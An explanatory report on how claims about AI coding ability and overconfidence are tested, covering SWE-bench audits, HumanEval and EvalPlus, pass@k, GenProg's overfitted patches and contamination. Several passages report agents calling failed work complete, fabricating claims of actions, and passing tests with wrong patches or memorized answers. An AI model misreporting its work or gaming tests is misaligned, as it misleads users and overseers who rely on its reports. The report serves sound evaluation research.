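# Testing the claims that AI outperforms programmers and overstates its own knowledge

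## What the two claims say and what a test of them must fix

A large language model is a computer program that has learned patterns from an enormous body of text and writes new text, including program code, piece by piece. A coding agent is a language model that can use a computer to read files, edit code and run commands over many steps, sometimes for hours without human intervention. Two claims about these systems are often made in public. One is that they now write software better than programmers do. The other is that they overstate what they know or have done. Researchers have tested both, and their results look contradictory because each claim is shorthand for several statements, which can be true or false independently of one another.

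### A year of work in one hour

On 3 January 2026 Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, posted on X about Claude Code, a coding agent from Google's rival Anthropic. Her team had been trying since the previous year to build "distributed agent orchestrators", systems that coordinate several AI agents. She had described the problem to Claude Code, and "it generated what we built last year in an hour". The post drew 5.4 million views within hours, according to PPC Land's *Google engineer's Claude Code confession rattles engineering teams* (2026). SlashGear's *Google Programmer Claims AI Solved A Problem* quotes the AI engineer Rohan Paul, who repeated the claim without her name or most of the context: "Claude Code matched 1 year of team output in 1 hour."

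Dogan's own account was narrower. In the posts that Willison (2026) copied to his blog, she wrote that the result was "not perfect", that her prompt was three paragraphs long, and that she was building "a toy version on top of some of the existing ideas" to try out the tool. In a clarification a day later, now at the top of The Decoder's *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour what her team* (2026), she wrote that Google had built several versions of the system during the year and that none had clearly won. She said that an agent given the best surviving ideas could produce a decent toy version in about an hour, and that this was a useful starting point but not production grade.

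The year and the hour were therefore spent on different work. In a reply that PPC Land quotes, she explained that her team had spent the twelve months validating options, and that by the end she knew which design was right. She also wrote in that reply that Claude Code found the design without instructions, which is hard to reconcile with her remark about prompting with the surviving ideas. Outsiders can't settle this, because she could not share Google's internal details. Her judgement is still decent evidence that an expert can get a good first version very quickly, but it is not a comparison between a machine and a team, since the two did not do the same job.

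### Tasks, scoring rule, people, conditions

The claim that AI beats programmers is incomplete without the tasks, the scoring rule, the people compared, and the conditions of time, tools, attempts and cost. In Dogan's case, the task was a toy version, the scoring rule was her own impression, the people were a team busy choosing between designs, and the conditions included a prompt written by someone who already knew the answer.

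Researchers usually fix the tasks and the scoring rule by building a benchmark, a set of tasks that every system attempts under the same scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best known, consists of problem reports from popular open-source Python projects. The agent must produce a patch, a proposed change to the existing code. A human developer had already written a fix for each problem, called the reference patch or gold patch (*Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, 2026). The grader runs tests, small programs that check what the code does. A patch passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the other tests still succeed.

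Benchmark builders hide these tests from the model so that it cannot write code to fit them. In *Multi-step SWE*, a benchmark of long programming jobs, one agent building a layout engine for web pages passed every public test but still got the size of some elements wrong. The public tests contained 2 cases of that kind, and the hidden tests contained 22. However, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers wrote many hidden tests to check one specific change, so the tests can reject a correct patch that solves the problem another way.

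Hiding the tests also does not prevent contamination, which occurs when a model's training text includes a benchmark's tasks or solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reports that OpenAI found three leading models could reproduce some of SWE-bench Verified's original fixes from memory. A high score on a contaminated benchmark partly reflects recall.

A model's success rate depends heavily on the type of task. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine models 69 jobs, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps in which the agent builds on its own earlier code. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 45.8% of its attempts to make existing software libraries run faster, but in only 1.3% of its attempts to carry a program through successive versions of a standard. The size of the software matters too. Leading models passed 80% on SWE-bench Verified some time ago, but the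 best of 28 agents resolved 14% of the 100 tasks in *LoLBench* (2026), which concern software systems that average 2.4 million lines of code.

Repair tasks also do not cover everything programmers ask of an agent. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, collected 4,782 sessions of software engineers at work and studied the one-third with at least three user messages. In those sessions, people also asked for plans, reviews, restructuring and answers about the code, and they switched between kinds of request within a session.

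The scoring rule can affect the result as much as the choice of tasks. In the same runs of *Multi-step SWE*, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the individual steps but only 18.5% of its attempts at whole chains, because a chain fails if any step fails. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), agents must speed up 32 programs without changing what they do. GPT-6.1 Terra kept all 32 correct and Kimi K3 only 28. Kimi K3 scored higher once the size of the speedup counted, 42.5% to 37.9%, though single runs can't establish a gap that small. Human review can also change the result. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project, would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. METR adds that the agents had no chance to revise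 their work after feedback, as a human would.

"Programmers" can mean very different opponents. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system beat the twelve finalists, who were among the best programmers in the world, at the AtCoder contest in 2026. Sometimes the AI is compared with a stored solution instead of a live competitor. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports 86 wins on 100 scientific coding tasks, in a test whose organiser it does not name. The agent started from a working program, had up to 12 hours to improve it, and won if it scored higher than the stored expert solution. An expert who stopped when the program was good enough for its purpose is a weaker opponent than one who is trying to beat a machine.

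Sometimes AI is compared with an estimate of how long a programmer would take. MirrorCode is a benchmark by METR and the research institute Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs without seeing their source code. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit in 14 hours for $251, a job that the researchers thought would take an unaided engineer 2 to 17 weeks. If the engineer works 40 hours a week, the model's estimated speed advantage ranges widely, from about 6 to 49 times.

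Test conditions, such as the number of attempts, are the easiest details to leave out of a summary. An agent that succeeds on three of every four attempts has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but only about a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. The choice of measure can change a ranking. In *Multi-step SWE*, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 17.8% of its attempts and Gemini 4 Argon 10.1%, but when a task counted as solved after any one success in four, Gemini led by 27.5% to 24.6%.

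A test must also fix the harness, the software that gives a model tools, instructions and limits during the test, because a score reflects the model and harness together. In *Zero2Repo* (2026), one task was solved only by GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's Codex harness. The same model in a harness called OpenCode passed 99.5% of the hidden tests, which was not enough to solve the task. The spending limit must be fixed too. According to MirrorCode's developers, many benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 per task, whereas one of their own largest runs cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days.

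### Four statements about overstated knowledge

The claim that AI overstates its knowledge needs similar treatment, because it combines four statements and evidence that would refute one of them would not refute the others.

A model overstates its knowledge if its confidence exceeds its accuracy. To test this, researchers ask the model for answers and the probability that each is right, then compare the average probability with the share of right answers. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, all now old, and found average confidence of 88% against 79% accuracy. Confidence at or below accuracy would refute the claim, and they found this on two easy question sets for all but the smallest model. The average therefore depends on the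 mix of questions, so a tester could use the same model to confirm the claim with hard questions or refute it with easy ones.

A model can also overstate its knowledge without stating a confidence percentage, by answering when it should decline. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 did this more than its predecessor, and that its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, rose 14 points to 50%.

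A different statement is that agents predict or announce success and then fail. It would be refuted if nearly all the work that an agent calls finished passed a sound grader. Zeng and colleagues labelled 2,157 final reports and found that in 52% of failed steps, the agent had reported the step complete and named no shortcoming. Steps with such a clean report still failed 57% of the time, against 65% of all steps, so a clean report was weak evidence of success. The figure varied widely between models, at 26% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 82% for Grok 4.7. A grader that rejects correct code would make any agent look worse on this measure than it is.

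An agent makes a fabricated claim when it reports running a test suite that it never ran or cites an article that does not exist, whatever the reason. This differs from wrongly calling its code complete, which may be a misjudgment. Testing for fabrication requires comparing the agent's claims with what it did and whether its sources exist. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of things afterwards. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the test is whether the reservation is in the database. The accusation of fabrication would fail if the logs showed every action the agent claimed and every source it cited existed, even if its code was full of errors.

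The remaining statement is that a model misdescribes what it knows or how it reached an answer. This is the hardest to test because there is seldom an independent record to check the description against. Running time is an exception. *AgentTime* (2026) compared agents' forecasts of how long they would work on a task with the measured times. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both tended to forecast too long, which is hardly boastful, and more information about the task did not reliably improve their forecasts. To test a model's explanation of an answer, a tester can change one element of the prompt, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions that element. If explanations named the elements that changed the answer and left out those that did not, that would be evidence against the statement.

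### Who is making the claim

Developers test their own products and choose what to publish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that a tester had used the model to migrate 680,000 lines of code in under a day, work that Anthropic said would have taken a team of engineers weeks. The tester is not named, and the estimate of weeks is a guess, since no team did the same job. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a longer technical document of the same date, states that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". Both can be true, since a migration is one task and a research job involves many.

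An independent evaluator has less to gain from a high score, though some evaluators are more independent than others. METR (2026) assessed the same model before its release, under an unpaid agreement that gave it ten business days of access. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed these terms at the top, so readers can take them into account.

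Press reports add errors that neither party made. Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5* attributed Anthropic's announcement to OpenAI and turned scores of 66.4% and 57.9% on a test of command-line work into "8.5% higher efficiency". The gap is 8.5 percentage points in score, not efficiency. Subtler errors do more damage because readers can mistake them for findings. The Decoder wrote that at least 59.4% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks are flawed, but OpenAI had found that share among only the 138 problems it audited, which it chose because models often failed them. That comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500.

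## How running tests grades generated code and automatic repairs

Most scores for AI-written code come from a grader that runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, without anyone reading the code. This kind of grading takes little effort and is repeatable, but a pass only means that the code gave the right results on those inputs. By 2015, research on automatic bug repair had shown that there can be a large gap between passing the tests and working on other inputs.

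### From task text to verdict

HumanEval is one of the earliest and most widely studied benchmarks of this kind. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it to test Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. (OpenAI later reused the name Codex for the harness mentioned above.) HumanEval has 164 short Python tasks. Each gives the model a description of what a function should do and the function's first line, which fixes its name and inputs. One task asks for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list. Its example is the list 5, 8, 7, 1, which should produce 12 because Python counts positions from zero, so 5 and 7 are at even positions.

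The model then writes the rest of the function. The software stops it when it begins something new, such as a second function. The software then moves the code to a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or malicious code can do no damage. The grader runs the task's tests there, an average of 7.7 per task, and the attempt passes only if it passes all of them.

Earlier graders compared the text of the generated code with a reference solution, which works badly because programmers can write the same function in many ways. Chen and colleagues checked BLEU, a common measure of text similarity, and found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. They also wrote the tasks by hand, because Codex had been trained on public code from GitHub and might already have seen solutions to existing tasks.

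### What pass@k measures

Codex solved 28.8% of the tasks with one attempt each, and 70.2% when it had 100 attempts at each. The measure behind both figures is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. To estimate it for a task, the tester generates n attempts, counts the number c that pass, and calculates:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. The fraction is therefore the chance that all k chosen attempts fail. The benchmark's score is the average of pass@k over all tasks.

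If a model makes 10 attempts and 3 pass, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. There are 252 possible sets of 5 attempts, and 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5, gives 0.832. Chen and colleagues showed that this formula is biased and used 200 attempts per task to get steadier estimates.

The same model with the same ten attempts thus scores 30% or 92%. The higher figure is useful only to someone who can tell which of the five attempts is right. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best attempt. They found that a version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of tasks in one attempt and 77.5% when they used the tests to pick the best of 100. When they instead picked the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, so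 most of the gain from 100 attempts depended on having the tests.

A large k can also produce a respectable score from very rare successes. On one example task, reversing a simple text scrambling, a single attempt by Codex had a 0.5% chance of passing. The chance of at least one pass in 100 independent attempts is about 39%, but a programmer who asked once would almost always get broken code.

### More tests, lower scores

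A handful of tests can miss ordinary mistakes. HumanEval's task 58 is to return the common elements of two lists, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT wrote a function that sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, a Python data type that does not preserve order. The function passed every HumanEval test because the elements happened to come out in the right order on those inputs.

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives this example and introduces EvalPlus, a system that adds tests to existing benchmarks. EvalPlus shows ChatGPT a task's reference solution and some existing test inputs, then asks for inputs that would exercise difficult cases, which yields about 30 per task. A conventional program generates about a thousand more by making small changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. For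 83 of the tasks, hand-written conditions filter out inputs that the function was never meant to handle. Finally, EvalPlus runs the model's code and the reference solution on the same inputs, and fails the code if any output differs.

The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764.1. The paper's count of 9.6 for the original is higher than 7.7 because four tasks check about a hundred random inputs each. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, or from 145 solved tasks to 125. ChatGPT's fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. The paper's abstract gives reductions of up to 28.9%, measured as shares of the old score, not in percentage points.

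Scores fell by different amounts, which showed that the old tests had ranked some models incorrectly. Phind-CodeLlama, a model with openly available weights, scored 71.3% on the old tests, behind ChatGPT, but dropped only to 67.1% on the new ones and overtook it. The lower scores did not require a large number of tests. When Liu and colleagues cut the set to about 16 well-chosen tests per task, GPT-4 still scored only 78.0%.

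Liu and colleagues also found faults in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. The date-checking solution rejected 31 December 1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets. The error had done little harm while the grader relied on fixed tests, none of which exposed it. But a grader that compares outputs with a faulty reference will fail correct code, so they had to rewrite the references before using them.

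HumanEval remains in use with these stronger tests. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026) builds conversations about code on HumanEval and on MBPP, a similar benchmark, and grades both with EvalPlus because the original tests let wrong code through. EvalPlus runs 105 tests per MBPP task instead of 3.

### GenProg's 55 repairs

Weak tests are more dangerous when a system can aim to pass them. Automatic program repair, which tries to fix bugs without a programmer, had this problem long before language models were used for it.

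GenProg was the best-known early system. It needs a program with a bug, at least one test that fails because of the bug, and a group of tests that the program already passes, which protect existing behaviour. GenProg finds the statements that run during the failing test and gives ten times more weight to those that do not run during passing tests. It then generates random patches. Each patch deletes a statement, inserts one copied from elsewhere in the program, or replaces one with such a copy. GenProg scores the patches by the tests they pass, combines and changes the better ones, and repeats this until a patch passes every test or time runs out.

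In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues ran GenProg on 105 bugs from eight open-source programs totalling 5.1 million lines of code. They reported that it repaired 55, at an average of 96 minutes and $7.32 per successful repair. The work won a bronze award that year at the Humies, a competition for "human-competitive" results, according to SIGEVO's *Scalable Human Competitive Software Repair*. The entry's slides from the 2012 GECCO conference list 60 repairs rather than 55, and compare 96 minutes with 40 hours.

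The 40 hours match the paper's figure for Tarsnap, a backup company that paid outsiders to report and fix faults and received a useful fix about every 40 hours. Tarsnap's developers checked each submission by hand, while GenProg's patches only had to pass the tests, so the human fixes were held to a stricter standard.

Three years later, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the 414 patches that GenProg's developers had published for the 55 bugs. Only 110 produced the right outputs on the tests they had supposedly passed, and only 5 were correct, repairing 2 of the 105 bugs.

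For 37 of the 55 bugs, no published patch even passed its own tests. The grader had simple faults. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, and did not check the image it produced. For the programming language PHP, the test script was itself a PHP program, and GenProg ran it with the version of PHP it had just patched. A bad patch could crash the script, and the grader discarded the part of the exit code that records a crash, so it counted the crash as a success.

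Most of the patches that did pass were no better. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 amounted to deleting functionality. They built Kali, a system that can only remove code, and it found patches that passed the tests for 27 bugs and correct patches for 3. GenProg found passing patches for 18 bugs and correct patches for 2. One of GenProg's patches for libtiff removed a safety check, which reopened a security hole that could let a remote attacker run code.

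Some of the critics were working on rival repair systems, and the paper compares GenProg unfavourably with two of them. But they published a test exposing the fault in each incorrect patch, so nobody has to rely on their judgement. They also reran GenProg with a repaired grader and the extra tests. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests that caught those, it produced none. Better tests exposed wrong patches but did not help GenProg find correct repairs, and Qi and colleagues suspected that most of these required edits it could not make.

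### Plausible and correct patches

Repair researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests. *ComPass* (2026), a study of methods for telling correct patches from merely plausible ones, defines a correct patch as one that also does what the developer's fix was meant to do. Researchers say that a plausible but incorrect patch overfits the tests.

The following function, made up for illustration but modelled on the removed safety checks, should return the first part of a piece of data and refuse requests for more data than there is:

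```python
def read_block(data, size):
    if size >= len(data):      # bug: should be >
        raise ValueError("block too large")
    return data[:size]
```

Two tests exist. Asking for 2 characters of "abcd" should return "ab", and it does. Asking for all 4 should return "abcd", but the function raises an error because the check is too strict. The correct patch changes ">=" to ">". A repair system that only needs to satisfy the tests can do this instead:

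```python
def read_block(data, size):
    return data[:size]
```

Both tests now pass. But a request for 9 characters returns "abcd" without warning, and the rest of the program may continue as if it had received all 9. A third test that requests more characters than the data contains would reject this patch and accept the correct one.

Tests can also reject correct patches, as OpenAI pointed out about SWE-bench Verified. For example, a test that required the exact wording of the error message would reject a patch that fixed the comparison but reworded the message. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 39 studies and benchmarks, cites a set of 177 patches judged correct, 45 of which differed in their code from the developers' patches.

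### Repairnator and the word "human-competitive"

*Human-competitive Patches in Automatic Program Repair with Repairnator* (Monperrus, Urli and colleagues, 2018) describes an attempt to meet a tougher standard for "human-competitive" with Repairnator, a repair bot for Java programs. The bot had to find its patch before the human developer did, and the developer had to judge the patch good enough to merge permanently into the project.

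Repairnator monitored open-source projects that use continuous integration, in which a server rebuilds the program and runs its tests after every change. When a test failed, the bot and the developer got the result at the same time, so the race to fix it was fair. In 2017 the bot analysed 11,523 builds with failing tests, reproduced 3,551 of the failures, and found 15 patches that made the tests pass. None of the patches met the standard, because they either came after the human fix or made the tests pass by coincidence.

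In the first half of 2018, five patches met it. The first took less than two hours. A build failed on 12 January shortly after 12:28, the bot had a patch at 13:18, a team member submitted it at 13:35, and the developer merged it with thanks at 14:10.

The developer believed the thanks were going to a person. The team had submitted the patches as Luc Esape, an invented junior engineer with a profile picture, because earlier research had found that developers accept contributions from bots less readily than those from people. The team later disclosed the deception on each submission. A team member also reviewed every patch before it was submitted, so the bot had some human help.

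Five merged patches show that a bot could sometimes fix a bug before a person did, but not how often. Monperrus and colleagues do not report the number of attempts for 2018, and the 2017 results suggest that success was rare. The standard is much better than GenProg's because it compares the bot with a person working on the same bug at the same time, and someone other than the bot's makers judges the patch. The result still depends on the reviewer, who may accept a faulty patch or reject a good one for its style.

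### Language models and overfitting

Unlike GenProg, which could only copy existing lines of code, a language model can write new ones, so it can generate a correct repair for many more bugs. It can still overfit to the tests, and the risk is highest when a coding agent writes its own tests and then revises its code until they pass, because the same misreading of the task can affect both the tests and the code.

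*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured how often patches that pass a model-written test fail the benchmark's hidden tests. The study used 449 problem reports from real Python projects. A model wrote a patch and, separately, a test based on the report. Among patches that passed the model's test, 50 of 229 (21.8%) failed the hidden tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 58 of 176 (33.0%) failed with GPT-4o.

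Next they let the model revise the code or the test for up to 15 rounds if the patch had failed. This brought another 22 of Claude's patches past the model-written test, but 14 of them (64%) failed the hidden tests, about three times the earlier failure rate. Showing the model only whether it had passed, and not the test itself, did not solve the problem.

One of their examples concerns Django, a framework for building websites. Its administration pages displayed some stored data with single quotation marks, as Python does, instead of the double ones used in the JSON data format. The model-written test checked one ordinary value, which the revised patch converted correctly. But the patch displayed a placeholder for any value that JSON cannot represent. The hidden tests included such a value and required the page to show it in Python's format.

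Even the real tests do not guarantee a good repair if the model can see them. When Ahmed and colleagues showed the models the hidden tests for the reported problem, 5.8% of the Claude patches that passed those tests broke something else in the program, as did 11.3% of GPT-4o's. These rates are a poor guide to today's agents because both models are old and the study does not separate wrong patches from correct ones that the hidden tests rejected. Still, the jump in the rates after revision is a good reason to distrust tests that an agent has already used to improve its code.

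A weaker test accepts more faulty repairs. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) reports a manual check of 31 patches that GPT-4o wrote for crashes in the core of an operating system. All 31 stopped the crash, but only 10 appeared to match the real fix. Another 7 changed the right functions without fixing the cause, and 14 were wrong.

*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) reports that 16.38% of the faulty repairs in that study passed all of the developers' tests. This figure is lower than the one from Ahmed and colleagues, but the two can't be compared because the first is a share of the wrong patches and the second is a share of the passing ones. For this reason, Wu and colleagues declined to calculate an overall rate of incorrect patches. The studies use different selections of patches and different ways of deciding which are correct.

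*Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study that found overfitting less troublesome than researchers had assumed, and therefore counts a bug as repaired if any of several patches passes the tests. According to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), software engineering researchers usually report plausible and correct patches separately, while AI researchers often report only whether patches pass the tests. Passing tests may be an adequate measure when the tests are strong, but it is risky when the system gets many attempts, because each wrong patch might pass.

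### How two kinds of error combine

A grader makes a false pass when it accepts wrong code and a false rejection when it refuses correct code. Let s be the true share of submissions that are correct, r the share of correct submissions that the grader rejects, and f the share of wrong submissions that it accepts. The measured pass rate is then:

measured pass rate = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)f

The first term is correct code that passes, and the second is wrong code that passes. If 60 of 100 submissions are correct, a grader with r = 15% and f = 25% rejects 9 of the 60 correct submissions and accepts 10 of the 40 wrong ones, so 51 + 10 = 61 pass. The measured rate of 61% is within one percentage point of the true rate of 60%, even though the grader misjudged 19 of the 100 submissions.

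The errors cancel only because of how good this particular model is. The same grader misjudges weaker and stronger models by a wide margin:

| True success rate | Measured pass rate | Share of passing code that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 54% |
| 60% | 61% | 16% |
| 90% | 79% | 3% |

Grading errors raise the weak model's score by 17 points and lower the strong model's by 11, so a true gap of 70 points shrinks to 42. An auditor who checks only for false passes will therefore conclude that scores are too high, and one who checks only for false rejections will conclude that they are too low. Auditors need both error rates to tell whether a score is too high or too low.

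The last column also shows why the share of passing patches that are wrong, such as the 21.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, depends both on the tests and on how many of the submissions were correct to begin with. GenProg rarely found a correct repair, so almost all of its passing patches were wrong.

Allowing more attempts makes it much more likely that a wrong program will pass the tests. Suppose a model cannot solve a task, but each wrong attempt has a 5% chance of passing. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 passes is over 99%, and in that case pass@100 counts the task as solved.

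Adding tests cannot raise the pass rate of a fixed set of submissions. It reduces false passes, but it can add false rejections if the new tests require details that the task left open. In one study that Wu and colleagues describe, automatically generated tests rejected 16 of 257 patches that researchers had labelled correct. Inspection showed that ten of the 16 were wrong and six were correct.

Those ten mistaken labels mean that s is uncertain too. Calculating either error rate requires someone to decide which patches are correct, and experts disagree. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers judging each one. All five agreed on only 118 patches.

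## Repair benchmarks built from real projects and what audits found in them

Judging patches by hand is slow, and experts often disagree. SWE-bench avoids both problems by grading with tests that software developers already wrote for their own projects. Two successors, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, supplied the headline coding scores at many model launches until audits found faults in both.

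### From a resolved issue to a task

Open-source projects leave a public record of their repairs. On GitHub, which hosts many of them, a user describes a bug or a missing feature in an "issue". A developer responds with a "pull request", a proposed change to the code that often includes new tests. If the maintainers accept the change, they merge it into the project.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the tasks in *SWE-bench* from these records. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after each fix, and kept the 2,294 tasks with at least one test that failed before the fix and passed after it.

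The model gets the issue text and the code from before the human fix. Its patch must make the fail-to-pass tests succeed without breaking the pass-to-pass tests, which already succeeded before that fix. Half of the tasks have at least 51 pass-to-pass tests.

Much of the difficulty is finding the right place to edit. The average issue is 195 words long, the average project has 438,000 lines of code, and the human fix changes about 33 of them. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. When Jimenez and colleagues gave it the files the human had edited, it still solved 4.8%.

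In this design, a test written for one fix can reject another correct one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user had noticed that a function ignored one of its settings and asked whether he was missing something. The developers decided to retire the setting and display a warning. The hidden test requires the exact wording of that warning, which they had settled in a discussion not given to the model.

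### The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified

To remove such tasks, OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators and 93 Python developers, who screened 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the description left too much open and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either point or reported another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the remainder and released them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

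GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. Some of the increase came from easier tasks. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 tasks would take a programmer less than 15 minutes, and only 45 would take more than an hour. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed impossible tasks as well as hard ones.

Companies and journalists soon used the scores to rank models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* called the model "the best model in the world for coding, agents, and computer use". ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* reported that it scored 80.9% on Verified, ahead of GPT-5.1 Codex Max at 77.9% and Gemini 3 Pro at 76.2%.

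A lead of three percentage points is 15 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. AI developers also did not always run the same tasks, because some would not work reliably on their computers. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489.

### The tasks that models kept failing

By early 2026 the best scores had almost stopped rising, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that o3, one of its models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

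They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 (35.5% of the 138), the tests were too strict and enforced details of the developers' own solution. In another 26 (18.8%), the tests checked behaviour that was not in the description. The remaining 7 had other faults.

The 82 faulty tasks are 59% of the tasks OpenAI audited, but about 16% of the whole benchmark. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Those are less likely to have tests that reject correct code, because o3 passed them consistently, but their tests could be too weak. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

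The task pylint-4551 shows how a test can be too strict. Pylint checks Python code, and one part of it, pyreverse, draws diagrams of a program's structure. The issue is a request for pyreverse to use type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable should hold. The developer who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file imports that function by name, but the name doesn't appear in the issue. If a model gives its function any other name, Python stops with an import error before checking any diagrams.

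In sympy-18199, the tests check for fixes that the task description doesn't mention. The description covers one bug in SymPy, a mathematics library. The function `nthroot_mod` is supposed to find numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p, but it misses x = 0 when a is divisible by p. The developer's pull request resolved this issue and two others, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

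Such faults should lower scores. If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. However, Tech Jack Solutions, a website that tabulates benchmark results, lists a score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, taken from the independent leaderboard vals.ai. If that score covers all 500 tasks, the model solved 475 of them, including at least 57 of the 82. A model can pass a strict test by remembering the detail it requires, or sometimes by guessing it, especially if the detail is the conventional choice.

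### Evidence that models had seen the answers

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly request. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". The code it was editing predated Django 4.1, so the model was using information about a later release.

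OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized about the tasks. GPT-5 received a task's identifier, description, reference patch and tests, and had 15 turns to elicit task details from the model being tested. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply contained, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer in its prompts.

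All three models could recall some of the fixes. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact condition one reference patch added. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function another patch changed, and quoted a comment from the deleted lines word for word. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier and produced details of the task's description and reference patch, including the line numbers.

This is strong evidence that all three models had seen at least some of the tasks and solutions in training. OpenAI says that this exposure made success more likely, but does not estimate by how much. The evidence does not establish how far scores would fall without the exposure, because OpenAI published selected examples, not the share of tasks that each model had memorized. A model may also have memorized the fix for a bug that it could have repaired anyway, or may reproduce a memorized fix only when asked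 for it directly.

The Django example is better evidence of an effect on scores, because GPT-5.2 recalled a useful detail while doing the task. But the detail seems to come from Django's release notes, which programmers also read, so GPT-5.2 could have recalled it without being trained on the benchmark.

One way to measure the effect is to compare a model's results on tasks from before and after its training data ends. Jimenez and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2023. Given the files that the human had edited, Claude 2 solved 4.87% of tasks from before 2023 and 4.23% of later ones. With so few successes, the comparison could have detected only a very large effect. This method no longer works for leading models, because they are all newer than the tasks.

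OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but many others kept using Verified. *TestJack* (2026), an October audit of coding benchmarks, still calls Verified the de facto standard for testing coding agents.

### SWE-Bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-Bench Pro* to offer harder tasks that models were less likely to have seen. They work at Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects: 731 public tasks, 858 they keep private to check for overfitting later, and 276 from private code they bought from startups.

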